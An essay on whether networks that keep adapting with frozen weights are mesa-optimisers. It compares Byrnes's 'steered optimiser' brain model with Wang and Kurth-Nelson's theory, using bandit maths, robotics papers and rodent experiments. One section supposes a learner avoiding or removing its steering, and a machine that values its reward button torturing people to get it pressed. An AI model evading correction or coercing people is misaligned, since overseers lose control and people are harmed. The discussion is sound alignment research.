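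The other qualification concerns the brain. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a version of the two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced what the mice chose next, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived had no effect on later choices. The mice seem to have used the reward itself, not the dopamine signal, as evidence about which state the task was in. This is a problem for the idea that dopamine always supplies the brain's reward input. It is much less of a problem for the broader theory, which allows the information to arrive through the senses, and it does not affect the result from the artificial network.

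### If the reward input fails

For the Bayesian bandit player, we can say precisely what would happen if the reward input really did stop, but the answer depends on which of two meanings of "stop" we use.

Recall the player who has had 3 rewards in 4 pulls on the left lever and 1 reward in 4 on the right. The estimated payouts are 4/6 and 2/6. Say the player is greedy and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. Now the reward input sticks at zero, while the levers go on paying as before. Each pull of the left lever looks like a failure, so after $n$ more pulls its estimate is

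$$\frac{4}{6+n}.$$

After 6 pulls, the left lever's estimate is 4/12, level with the right lever's. After 7 it is 4/13, about 0.31, which is below 2/6, so the player abandons the better lever. The right lever then appears to fail too, so its estimate drops to 2/7 after one pull and the player goes back to the left. The player then keeps switching between the two as both estimates fall towards zero. In the long run, the left lever gets about two-thirds of the pulls, because its estimate has a numerator of 4 and the right lever's has a numerator of 2.

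If the levers truly pay 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, staying on the left would earn 0.75 per pull. The misled player ends up earning about

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.25 \approx 0.58.$$

The player still updates on every pull and changes its behaviour in response. But the updates now make it worse at the task, because they follow the input rather than the payoff.

Alternatively, the player may know that the reading is missing. Let $p$ be a lever's payout probability. With no reading, the player has to allow for both a win, with probability $p$, and a loss, with probability $1-p$:

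$$P(p \mid \text{no reading}) \propto P(p)\,[\,p + (1-p)\,] = P(p).$$

The beliefs do not change. The estimates stay at 4/6 and 2/6 and the player keeps pulling the left lever indefinitely. It has stopped learning about the levers, although it still acts on what it learned earlier. (This assumes that readings go missing at random. If the sensor failed only after wins, a missing reading would itself be evidence of a win.)

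A trained network might do neither of these things. In the usual set-up, it receives an input of zero both when a reading is missing and when a lever gives no reward, so it cannot tell the two apart. It might treat the zeros as losses for a while. But bandits with fixed probabilities almost never produce a lever that rewards often and then never again, followed by a second lever that never rewards either, so training has done little to shape the network's response to that sequence. A network could learn to handle missing readings if researchers gave it an extra input to mark them and trained it on episodes in which they occur.

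In both calculations, useful learning ends when the reward input does. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their networks performed at chance on bandits without that input. A pull in a bandit reveals only its payout, so no other observation can replace the reward.

### Adapting without any reward input

Other tasks provide feedback besides reward. A robot with two crossed motor wires can detect the fault by comparing the movement it tried to make with the one it made, without anyone grading the result. In such tasks, an inner learner can adapt even after training reward and reward input have both stopped.

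Some methods described as reward-free only change the form of the feedback. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a transformer learns new tasks in context from preferences, which indicate that one option was better than another without scoring either. Preferences replace reward in both training and deployment, and the method performs comparably to those trained with full rewards. The network still depends on an outside judgement of how well things are going, so it is less independent than the robot. Language models may be different again, since Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards in a model's context hardly affected its improvement.

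Robotics offers clearer cases. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to help policies that work from camera images cope with changes in colour, lighting and background. Each policy has a feature extractor, which processes the image, and a second part, which chooses the action. During training, the feature extractor learns both from reward and from a prediction task that needs no human labels. For control tasks, the network predicts an action from the images before and after it. For navigation, it predicts how far an image has been rotated.

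There was no reward at deployment, but the system could still train on the prediction task, because a robot always has a record of the action it has just taken. The system kept adjusting the feature extractor to improve its predictions and did not change the part that chooses actions. This improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. In one task, a simulated figure had to walk in a world with changed colours. Adaptation raised its score from 406 to 468, and from 3,830 to 5,505 in episodes ten times as long, so the relative gain was larger in the longer episodes.

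The weights changed in that system, which makes it different from a frozen inner learner. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, kept all the network's weights fixed at deployment. Their robots handled objects with hidden properties, such as a bar whose centre of mass could be anywhere along its length. The system, SCOUT, keeps a short list of numbers, $q$, that represents its current belief about such properties. One network, $f$, uses the belief to predict the outcome of an action, and another uses it to choose actions. After each attempt, the system changes $q$ to reduce its prediction error over the attempts so far:

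$$L(q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert f(q, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2, \qquad q \leftarrow q - \alpha \nabla_q L(q).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observed before action $a_t$, and $E(o_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of what it observed afterwards. If the bar tilts further to the left than $f$ predicted, the belief changes until $f$ predicts the observed tilt, and the next grasp shifts accordingly.

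No part of this process uses reward. Even the outer learner used imitation, adjusting the weights so that the updated belief led to the correct action, which the researchers took from the simulator. On a benchmark of doors that look alike but open in different ways, SCOUT succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that did not adapt.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler network that read the record of its earlier attempts and had no explicit update rule. It is closer to the recurrent networks in the dispute, because all its adaptation had to happen in its activations. When sliding a brick over a surface of unknown friction, it needed an average of 3.92 attempts, compared with 6.39 for the version without adaptation and 3.37 for SCOUT. It did much less well on the doors, succeeding 68% of the time. Still, the brick result shows that a network with frozen weights can improve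 through experience without receiving any reward.

These systems improve their description of the situation. SCOUT can reach an equally low prediction error whether the door opens or stays shut, so its standard for ranking beliefs does not favour one outcome over another. It tends to open doors because of the fixed weights that turn its beliefs into actions, and those weights came from imitation.

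Training also limits the adaptation. SCOUT needed an average of 2.25 attempts to pick up a bar whose centre of mass was in a position it had trained on. For positions that Li and colleagues left out of training, it needed 4.56, only slightly fewer than the 4.96 needed by the version that did not adapt.

### Carrying a stand-in for reward

Some systems do have an internal signal that ranks outcomes or actions. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, built one for robots that may break down where nobody can measure their performance. In simulation, they trained a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) and a reward predictor that estimates the reward in each predicted situation. At deployment they froze the reward predictor. The robot kept updating its model of how its body moves, used that model to predict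 possible futures, and trained its policy on them using rewards from the frozen predictor.

They tested this on a simulated rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters, and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. Each had 60 minutes to adapt. Policies that did not adapt failed badly in all three tasks. The reward-free robots recovered quickly at first but never did as well as robots that received the true rewards. Their performance later became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm.

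Orsula and colleagues think the decline occurred because the world model's internal states drifted. The reward predictor had learned to score those states as they were in training. As the world model changed, the same state could come to represent a different situation, and its frozen score would no longer be right. An internal standard can therefore stay fixed and still stop tracking what it was trained to track. Hansen and colleagues saw no such decline in their robots over long episodes, and suggest this is because their system kept working on the same prediction task as in training.

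The space robots' designers decided that there should be a reward predictor and trained it to match the true reward. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, left more of this to the outer learner. NoRML, short for No-Reward Meta-Learning, builds on a method called MAML, which looks for starting weights that can adapt to a new task in one update. MAML needs rewards for that update. NoRML replaces them with a small network, $A_\psi$, that scores each action from the situation before it, the action and the situation after it:

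$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

$w_t$ is the score that $A_\psi$ gives to the action at time $t$, and the update makes actions with high scores more likely. The offset changes the weights in the same way for every task, which lets the policy explore more before the update than after it. During training, the outer learner measures how much reward the policy earns after the update and adjusts $\theta$, the offset and $A_\psi$ to increase that reward. At deployment, the update needs only a record of what the agent did and what happened.

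In the simplest test, an agent had to move from the origin of a plane to the point (1, 0), but an unknown rotation changed the direction of every step. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores that $A_\psi$ gave to steps in different directions when there was no rotation. The scores were highest for the step straight towards the goal and fell smoothly on both sides, although $A_\psi$ had never received a reward as input. NoRML also outperformed MAML on a simulated running robot whose two hip motor signals could be swapped. NoRML could adapt reasonably well after one trial run, while MAML needed at least five to do about as well.

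Yang and colleagues write that the algorithm must develop "its own internal notion of reward". Of these systems, this one comes closest to what the argument for a mesa-optimiser requires, but the phrase is a little too strong. Training selected the scores for their effect on one weight update. Yang and colleagues say that the scores can differ greatly from an action's true advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour. A high score may mean only that pushing the policy toward that action will correct the policy.

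The method also depends on the goal staying the same. As *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, NoRML assumes that the change in the task shows up in the record of situations and actions. If the goal moved to (−1, 0), the record would look the same, and the scores would still favour the old goal.

The following table lists the robotic systems. All of them adapt without new reward, either from training or as an input, although the researchers still judge them by the task's payoff.

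| System | What replaces reward | Who or what chose it | What changes at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Error in predicting an action or a rotation | The designers | Weights of the feature extractor |
| Li and colleagues, SCOUT | Error in predicting an action's outcome | The designers; imitation training made the updates useful for acting | The belief $q$; all weights stay fixed |
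| Orsula and colleagues | A frozen reward predictor | The designers, who trained it on true rewards | Weights of the world model and the policy |
| Yang and colleagues, NoRML | Learned scores for actions | The outer learner, using reward; the designers decided where the scores would act | Weights of the policy |

The second step of the argument holds more strongly for these systems than for the DeepMind networks, because no current reward of any kind drives their adaptation. But past reward often shaped whatever replaced it. In most of these systems, people also chose the replacement signal and wrote the update rule that uses it, so they can tell what the system is adapting towards. Alignment researchers are more worried about a signal that emerges during training in a network nobody designed to contain one.

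### Could training invent a reward function?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher who responded to Scholl's post in 2020, suggested how this could happen. If the outer learner rarely receives reward, it learns slowly. An inner learner might then implement its own reward function that gives faster feedback, and training would favour it because it learned more quickly. Demski thought it was perhaps more likely that the inner learner compensates for an outer learning rate that is too slow or too inflexible for the task.

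NoRML shows that the first mechanism can work. In one version of the rotated-steps task, the agent received −1 for every step until it came close to the goal, so the reward didn't indicate whether a particular step was good. MAML did far worse than it had with more informative rewards. NoRML still learned scores that peaked in the direction of the goal and declined smoothly on either side. The outer learner had turned an uninformative reward into detailed feedback on each step. But the designers had provided a separate network for the scores and a rule for using them. In an ordinary recurrent network, training would have to create both.

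The mechanism also seems a poor explanation for the bandit networks. A bandit gives its reward immediately after each pull, so a reward function of the network's own could hardly provide faster feedback. Such a function would be more useful in long tasks with rare rewards, so those would be better places to look for one.

Researchers have also trained reward functions on purpose. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) defines an intrinsic reward as one that belongs to the agent's own learning algorithm, unlike the extrinsic reward of the original task. Programmers usually write intrinsic rewards by hand, for example to make an agent explore. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an outer learner instead learns them through gradient-based training over many "lifetimes" of many episodes each. The learned rewards encouraged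 agents both to explore and to use what they had found. Something like curiosity emerged when it helped with the training tasks, although nobody had specified it.

These rewards could also guide agents with different sets of actions or different learning algorithms, whereas policies could not transfer in this way. The paper attributes this to rewards capturing knowledge of "what" to do and policies capturing knowledge of "how" to do it. A learned reward that can train a quite different agent is a standard that nobody wrote, separate from any one agent's habits. The experiments were small proofs of concept, though, and the researchers knew where the reward function was because they had built it as a separate component. A frozen recurrent network has no such component to inspect, and its continued learning looks much the same from outside whether it contains a reward function or only tracks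 which lever has produced reward.

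## How an outer signal steers a learner while it runs

A steered optimiser's reward function is easy to find. In the simplest version of Byrnes's proposal, a second system calculates rewards and sends them to the learner. The learner has to turn those rewards into goals, and it may go long periods without receiving a reward.

### From reward to goal

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, programmers write the inner algorithm but never edit or reset it once it is running. Its goals develop in roughly this order:

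1. The learner finds patterns in its inputs, and then patterns among those patterns, until it has a model of the world.
2. The second system sends rewards, and the learner works out which things in its model predict them.
3. The learner adopts those things as goals.
4. It uses the same model to plan how to bring them about.

Byrnes would like to write the goal into the program, which would be simpler, but thinks it may be impossible. If programmers want a machine to make paperclips, they have to connect the goal to the machine's concept of a paperclip, which forms only after the machine has been running for a while. They can still reward the machine for making paperclips, even if they don't know how it represents them.

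Byrnes also mentions other ways to steer a learner. Someone with tools for reading its internal state could add or delete goals by hand. Programmers could also install a microphone, so that whatever concepts a spoken command activates become the learner's goals. People could therefore keep steering a learner after its reward stops.

A learner that understands the steering may be able to avoid it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction. An alien who designed the human brain to make people take this drug might include a mechanism that makes the drug a goal once the brain detects it. The mechanism would work on people who tried the drug, but not on people who understood the danger and stayed away, because merely thinking about the drug doesn't trigger it. Byrnes suggests that an AI might be easier to steer if the signals also responded to what it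 was imagining or planning.

One reader commented that a steered optimiser has an incentive to remove the steering as fast as possible. Byrnes replied that people could hopefully steer it into accepting further steering. But he is protective of some of his own goals. He wouldn't mind losing his taste for chocolate, but if making the world a better place began to feel pointless, he would want to alter his brain until it felt fulfilling again.

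### The brain in two parts

Byrnes based this design on the brain, and he later developed the comparison in more detail in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains reactions and drives that the genome specifies, such as a rule that rewards the cortex for finding food when the animal is undernourished.

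On this view, a squirrel and a human can have broadly similar learning algorithms and still learn to do very different things. A squirrel's Steering Subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward high social status. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified and that his division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers of the brain sit on top of an old reptilian one. But he rejects that theory's evolutionary story and thinks even the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems.

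The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what the Learning Subsystem knows, so it needs its own senses. For example, mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it could be a bird. The genome can't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent such a shape. Instead, a separate visual system in the brainstem detects the shape without any learning.

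Detectors like this can recognise pain, sweetness or a steep drop, but not debt or soy sauce. Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives, which belong to the Steering Subsystem, from explicit goals. A goal such as getting out of debt comes from drives interacting with concepts the person has learned.

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* describes a Learning Subsystem in which one part proposes thoughts and plans and another, the value function, estimates how good each one is. Byrnes calls this estimate the "valence guess". The Steering Subsystem produces the "actual valence", from which the value function learns. It can override the guess when it has evidence of its own, such as pain, and otherwise leaves the guess unchanged.

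In this model, inner alignment means that the value function ranks plans by the actual reward they would bring, and outer alignment means that the rewards match what the designers intended. Byrnes took both terms from Hubinger and colleagues but warns that he uses them for a different arrangement. Either kind of alignment can fail. For example, if a supervisor presses a button to reward the machine for following instructions, the machine might care about the button instead. Byrnes imagines it torturing people unless they press it.

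The learner uses its value function to rank its options, so the value function is an internal objective. A steered optimiser also has an internal objective, which outside rewards shaped. This is a difficulty for the argument that a system is a mesa-optimiser because it keeps learning, since that argument relies on the inference that a system with an internal source for its objective is not steered.

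An AI developer who followed this plan would have to write a Steering Subsystem. It could contain drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects it to lack human social instincts by default, because developers would have to work out how those instincts function and then decide to include them.

### When the signal stops

The simple rule that Wang and Kurth-Nelson fitted to their network's choices also shows what can happen to a goal when reward stops. Let $V$ be the value that a learner places on some activity, $r$ the reward it receives, and $\alpha$ the learning rate:

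$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V).$$

Say that $\alpha = 0.1$ and that a long run of rewards has brought $V$ to 1.

If the reward falls to zero and updating continues, $V$ shrinks by a tenth on each trial, to $0.9^n$ after $n$ trials. That is about 0.35 after 10 trials and 0.12 after 20. If updating stops, $V$ stays at 1 however long the gap lasts.

Experiments on monkeys show that the brain can treat a missing reward as a zero. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an earlier post that Byrnes now says contains important errors, describes this work by Wolfram Schultz. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came before juice, their dopamine neurons fired in a burst at the light and not at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, its absence produced a signal of its own, a drop in dopamine below the usual level at the time the juice was due.

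This can happen only if the brain expects a reward at a particular time and can detect that it hasn't come. Many human goals have no such check. Byrnes's hermit, who works for years on clever turns of phrase, may have come to value them because they once impressed people. Byrnes thinks humans have an innate desire for social approval and that the brain outside the cortex can somehow detect approval. But he thinks only the neocortex understands language, so no other part of the brain can tell whether a phrase is clever.

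If the writer lived among people and never impressed any of them, each failure would act like a reward of zero, and the writer might eventually stop trying. A hermit gets neither approval nor disapproval, so in Byrnes's later model, nothing overrides the valence guess. If the value function then learns from its own guess, $r$ in the formula equals $V$, so the update is $\alpha(V - V) = 0$ and the goal persists.

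The hermit can also acquire new goals. Suppose that reading old poems turns out to help with writing clever phrases. Let $U$ be the value of reading poems, which starts at zero. In the learning rule that the monkey experiments made famous, the prediction error is the current reward plus the value of the current situation, minus the value of the previous one. Reading poems brings no reward, but it leads to an activity with value $V$, so the prediction error is $0 + V - U$ and the update is

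$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha(V - U).$$

The learner gets a positive prediction error without any reward. The table shows how both values change after the last reward, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one update of each value per trial.

| Trials since the last reward | $V$ if each trial counts as a zero | $U$ in that case | $V$ if nothing checks it | $U$ in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
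| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |

Even when the old goal is fading, the new one gains value for about ten trials before it fades too. If nothing weakens the old goal, the new one becomes almost as valuable and stays that way. A steered learner can therefore keep learning, and even form new goals, through a long gap in reward, so continued learning alone doesn't show that a system isn't steered.

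The rule is a simplification. In the monkey experiments, the response to the light grew faster than the response to the juice faded, but the rule predicts that they change in step. The conclusion about gaps in reward still holds, because it requires only that the learner can use its own estimates when no outside signal contradicts them.

Byrnes gives curiosity as another example of a signal that can stop. He thinks an AI built like a brain would need an innate curiosity drive early on, because it would know nothing and otherwise have no reason to explore. Later, the developers could probably turn the drive off. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that seeking new information helps, so it would keep exploring. Someone who saw only this later stage might conclude that its curiosity had never depended on an outside signal.

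Byrnes claims that all such goals trace back to signals from outside the cortex. The hermit's goals fit this claim, since $U$ got its value from $V$, and $V$ got its value from past rewards. The claim is plausible, but it is about where goals come from, and goals can outlast the signals that produced them. It also doesn't distinguish steered optimisers from mesa-optimisers, because outer reward also guided the training that produced the mesa-objective.

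### The dispute about the prefrontal cortex

Wang and Kurth-Nelson call the prefrontal cortex a "free-standing learning system" that dopamine trains. They treat the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it as one large recurrent network. The basal ganglia are a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum.

In both Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory and Byrnes's model, signals from the brainstem train the cortex and the striatum. The dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem and so belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. But Byrnes thinks the genome provides the cortex's learning algorithms and experience fills in the content. Wang and Kurth-Nelson think dopamine also trains the cortex to run a second learning algorithm, which need not resemble the one that produced it.

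This difference helps explain why Byrnes rejects the term "mesa-optimiser" for the prefrontal cortex. If the genome already supplies the cortex's learning algorithm, dopamine doesn't need to search for one. If Wang and Kurth-Nelson are right, dopamine-driven learning works somewhat like a base optimiser and could produce a mesa-optimiser. Their theory doesn't show that it has, because a learning algorithm need not search through options or represent an objective.

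"Free-standing" is also a little misleading, since the network's choices still depended on a reward signal in the simulation with altered prediction errors. In this theory, the dopamine system also depends on the prefrontal network. The network provides the expectation used to calculate each prediction error, so it helps produce the signal that trains it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson predict that damage to the prefrontal cortex would stop dopamine signals from reflecting an animal's knowledge of how a task works. They also predict that interfering with dopamine early in training would make it harder for animals to learn to behave like planners.

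Scholl doubted that dopamine labels much of what the prefrontal cortex handles. Byrnes answered by distinguishing predictions of reward from checks on those predictions. He suspected that nearly every thought a person has carries a higher predicted reward than the other thoughts the person could have had. But outside signals, such as pain or the fear of heights, check few of those predictions.

Scholl and Byrnes agree that outside feedback is rare. Another reader had suggested that the dopamine system would quickly correct any misalignment in the prefrontal cortex. Scholl doubted this and thought the inner learner might come to pursue its own estimates of reward more than the reward itself. This is close to what happens to the hermit. Byrnes's model allows for the problem Scholl raised, but he describes it as a failure of inner alignment in a steered optimiser.

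### Blocking slow learning in mice

If Wang and Kurth-Nelson are right, blocking changes in the connections between neurons should impair slow learning across many sessions but leave fast learning within a session intact. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this prediction in mice by studying the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

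The mice licked a spout on the left or the right to get water. One spout was more likely to be filled than the other, with chances of 0.6 and 0.1 in some blocks and 0.525 and 0.175 in others. These chances changed every 60 to 80 trials without a cue, so a mouse had to track which spout had recently given water. The mice got better at this over many sessions. Hattori and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the task and changed their weights only between sessions of 500 trials. The networks learned to follow recent rewards within a session, while their weights were fixed. The networks used ordinary recurrent units, so the result doesn't depend on the gates in LSTM units.

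To block slow learning, the researchers used a virus to give neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a light-sensitive protein. When they shone light on it, the protein inhibited CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. This prevented new strengthening but left existing connections intact. In other mice, they used light to silence the area.

| What the researchers blocked | In which mice | What happened |
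|---|---|---|
| Strengthening of connections, after every choice for 30 sessions | Five mice learning the task | They did as well as untreated mice at first, then fell behind |
| Strengthening of connections, in alternate sessions | Five mice that had already mastered the task | No detectable change |
| Activity before a choice, in about 13% of trials | Six mice that had already mastered the task | Past rewards had little influence on the choice |

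The experienced mice still learned from trial to trial when their connections couldn't strengthen in the usual way. When the researchers silenced the area, the mice mostly fell back on a preference for one side, unrelated to recent rewards. The trained networks also relied less on past rewards with 30% of their units silenced.

These results support the idea that slow changes in connections build a fast learner that works through activity. They also count against the view that the genome supplies the brain's whole fast learning algorithm, because the mice had to learn how to learn from reward in this task. But Byrnes expects the Learning Subsystem to acquire useful strategies, as in his curiosity example, so he could say that a fast method of tracking rewards is another strategy a steered learner has acquired.

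The experiment didn't freeze the mouse's brain as researchers can freeze a network. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that the protein doesn't block some kinds of change, such as brief shifts in how much transmitter a neuron releases. They blocked strengthening in only one area, and other areas could have stored the value of each spout in their own connections. The silencing experiment gives some reason to suspect this. After a silenced trial, the mice soon went back to using past rewards. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex had been the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased the record. Hattori and colleagues think other regions help maintain and update values.

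The mice that learned more slowly still improved, so this kind of strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex seems to make slow learning efficient but not to be the only way it can happen. The experiment also kept rewarding the experienced mice with water, and they could use each outcome to decide where to lick next, much as the frozen DeepMind networks used their reward input.

### When a reward becomes a reason to leave

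A newer study shows that learning can change how a reward affects the brain. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they looked for sweetened milk in a maze with three patches of two reward ports each. In the first phase, each port's chance of giving milk stayed the same for 60 trials at a time, so a rat could do well by returning to ports that had recently given milk. In the second phase, a port's chance of giving milk fell whenever the rat returned to it without leaving the patch, and recovered once the rat visited a different patch.

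On the first day of the second phase, the rats usually stayed in a patch until the milk ran out. By the fifth to seventh days, they were making short trips from the best patch to a poorer one, often going back even when the poorer one had just given them milk.

The researchers used the recordings to estimate "switch value", or how attractive leaving the current patch was compared with staying. On the first day, getting milk on arrival in a patch lowered this value. A few days later, the value rose after the rat's first visit even when the visit had produced milk. In three of the four rats, the recorded activity also came to reflect a patch's recovery when the rat returned to it, before the rat knew whether there was milk.

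The milk still mattered, because the rats used it to work out which patches were best. But its immediate effect depended on the rule they had learned. Anyone steering a rat with milk would need to know that rule to predict which way the rat would go. The same is true of Byrnes's steered optimiser, because the effect of a reward depends on how the learner models it.

Sun and colleagues think their results support the theory that slow learning shapes the activity that carries out fast learning. They didn't measure or block changes in connections, so their evidence on this point is weaker than the evidence from mice. A learner with an innate planning algorithm could also have discovered that patches run out and recover, so we can't use the results to choose between Byrnes's view and that of Wang and Kurth-Nelson.

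The role of dopamine is still uncertain. The mice that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues studied didn't seem to need the dopamine signal to learn from a reward, but dopamine may have trained them over many sessions to use rewards as evidence.

None of these experiments recreates the hermit's situation, because the animals kept receiving water or milk. A closer test would withhold reward for a long time and compare two learned goals, one whose failure the brainstem can detect and one whose failure it can't. If Byrnes is right, the first goal should fade much sooner than the second.

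## Whether continued learning is evidence of an internal objective

The third step in the argument for a mesa-optimiser is that something inside the system supplies an objective. Programmers build a steered optimiser to rank its plans by a value function. Nobody programmed DeepMind's networks to rank options, so the evidence for an objective has to come from their continued improvement after their weights were frozen. Several people who replied to Scholl thought this barely counted as evidence.

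### Why Shah expected the result

If the better lever changes between episodes and the network can't see which it is, any good policy has to use what has happened so far. Rohin Shah therefore thought the result shouldn't have surprised anyone who knew basic reinforcement learning theory. A program that plays Pong moves the paddle according to where the ball is, and people don't call this learning. In a bandit, the useful observations are past rewards. AI researchers already called methods of solving bandits "learning algorithms", so a policy that responded to its observations sounded like a learning algorithm that had emerged spontaneously.

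Shah accepted that training had produced a separate learning algorithm in the networks' activations. But Shah thought the paper provided about zero evidence of "mesa-optimisation", if the term means that the weights encode a search algorithm.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that training produced internal search, and let $E$ be the observation that performance keeps improving after the freeze. Suppose that $S$ has a prior probability of 20%, and that $E$ has a probability of 0.99 if there is search and 0.95 if there isn't. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) Then

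$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.20}{0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.198}{0.958} \approx 0.21.$$

The probability of search rises from 20% to about 21%. It would take 34 independent observations of this strength to raise it to 50%. More bandit experiments wouldn't be independent, because the same explanation, which doesn't involve search, accounts for all their results. A failure to keep improving would have been more informative, lowering the probability of search to about 5%.

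The answer depends heavily on how likely continued learning seems without search:

| Assumed probability of continued learning without search | Resulting probability of search |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.70 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 83% |

This may explain why people reacted so differently to Scholl's post. Someone astonished that a network can learn with frozen weights is presumably starting from one of the lower rows, where a large update is correct. Once they see that a memory and a simple rule would be enough, the top row applies and they should undo most of the update. One commenter suggested that the paper might reasonably change the views of people who didn't know reinforcement learning, even if it shouldn't change the views of those who did. Shah agreed, but thought it was pretty bad for members of an alignment forum not to know the subject.

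The figure of 0.95 may be too high. Another commenter asked Shah why anyone should expect training to find a near-optimal policy. Shah conceded that reinforcement learning often fails without heavy tuning, but pointed out that researchers tend to publish the policies that work. On Harlow's task, only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, so 0.95 would be much too high for a single network. But a lower figure strengthens the case for search only if search would have made success more likely. If the probabilities of success with and without search both fall, say to 0.30 and 0.28, the probability of search is still about 21%.

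Reviewers raised a similar objection to the 2020 paper by Mikulik and colleagues, which found that trained networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents. One reviewer thought it obvious that training would work if the network could represent the best policy and the feedback favoured that policy. Another asked why anyone would expect a different result on such simple problems, and wanted experiments that could distinguish the Bayesian account from other explanations. The researchers replied that the match in behaviour was expected, but that theory had not settled how the networks would organise information internally.

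### A simple rule, and a slightly better one

Evan Hubinger objected more generally that results of this kind aren't evidence about a model's internal structure. They therefore can't be evidence of mesa-optimisation, which Hubinger defines by internal structure.

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective an ideal observer would infer from watching it. Arguably everything has one, including bricks and bottle caps, although a bottle cap's objective may be nothing more than behaving like a bottle cap. "It tries to get reward" describes a frozen bandit network's behavioural objective well, but it doesn't show whether the network contains a standard that it uses to rank its options.

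The forum page *All of Nevan Wichers's Comments + Replies* suggests one thing the network might be doing if it isn't searching. It might, with 90% probability, choose the image that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. Such a policy never has to consider possible actions and score them. Wichers added that, for such a policy, the reward it receives as an input is just another part of the situation.

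An even simpler rule is perfect for Harlow's task. A player can guess once, then stay with that picture if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The fourteen successful networks also had to learn to distinguish the pictures, but one remembered bit is enough to explain their jump from guessing on the first trial to choosing correctly on the second.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, replied that the networks seem to do more than pull whichever lever won recently. That rule is not optimal, and a single neuron tracking the winning lever could implement it. Researchers argue that the networks' activations track the statistics a Bayesian player would need, and Branwen pointed to the many units whose activity varies with quantities in the task.

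A small example shows how behaviour can separate these possibilities. Say that one lever pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and chance decides which is which. One player stays after a win and switches after a loss. Another keeps a running score. A win on the left or a loss on the right adds one, and a loss on the left or a win on the right subtracts one. This player pulls left when the score is positive and right when it is negative, and tosses a coin when it is zero. Their expected rewards are as follows:

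| Pull | Stay after a win, switch after a loss | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.726 |

The first player stops improving after one pull, while the second keeps getting closer to 0.75. Wichers's rule has a longer memory than the first player and would do better, but its random choices limit it to 0.725. Branwen's reply is right that if a frozen network keeps improving over many pulls and ends up above that limit, it must be doing something better than repeating recent winners.

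But the running score is also a fixed rule, and it needs only one stored number. A player following it doesn't simulate future pulls or compare plans, so evidence against Wichers's particular rule is not yet evidence for search.

The theory Branwen cites has the same limit. Ortega and colleagues describe the adaptation as "a state-machine of sufficient statistics" in the network's memory. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision, such as the number of wins and losses on each lever. They also say the network amortises the Bayesian calculation, which means training does the heavy computation in advance. Branwen notes that a fairly simple decision rule can then act on the summary, and quotes a 2002 thesis by Michael Duff that compares the process to compiling a learning strategy and loading it into an agent. If these networks work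 this way, much of the search took place before the weights were frozen.

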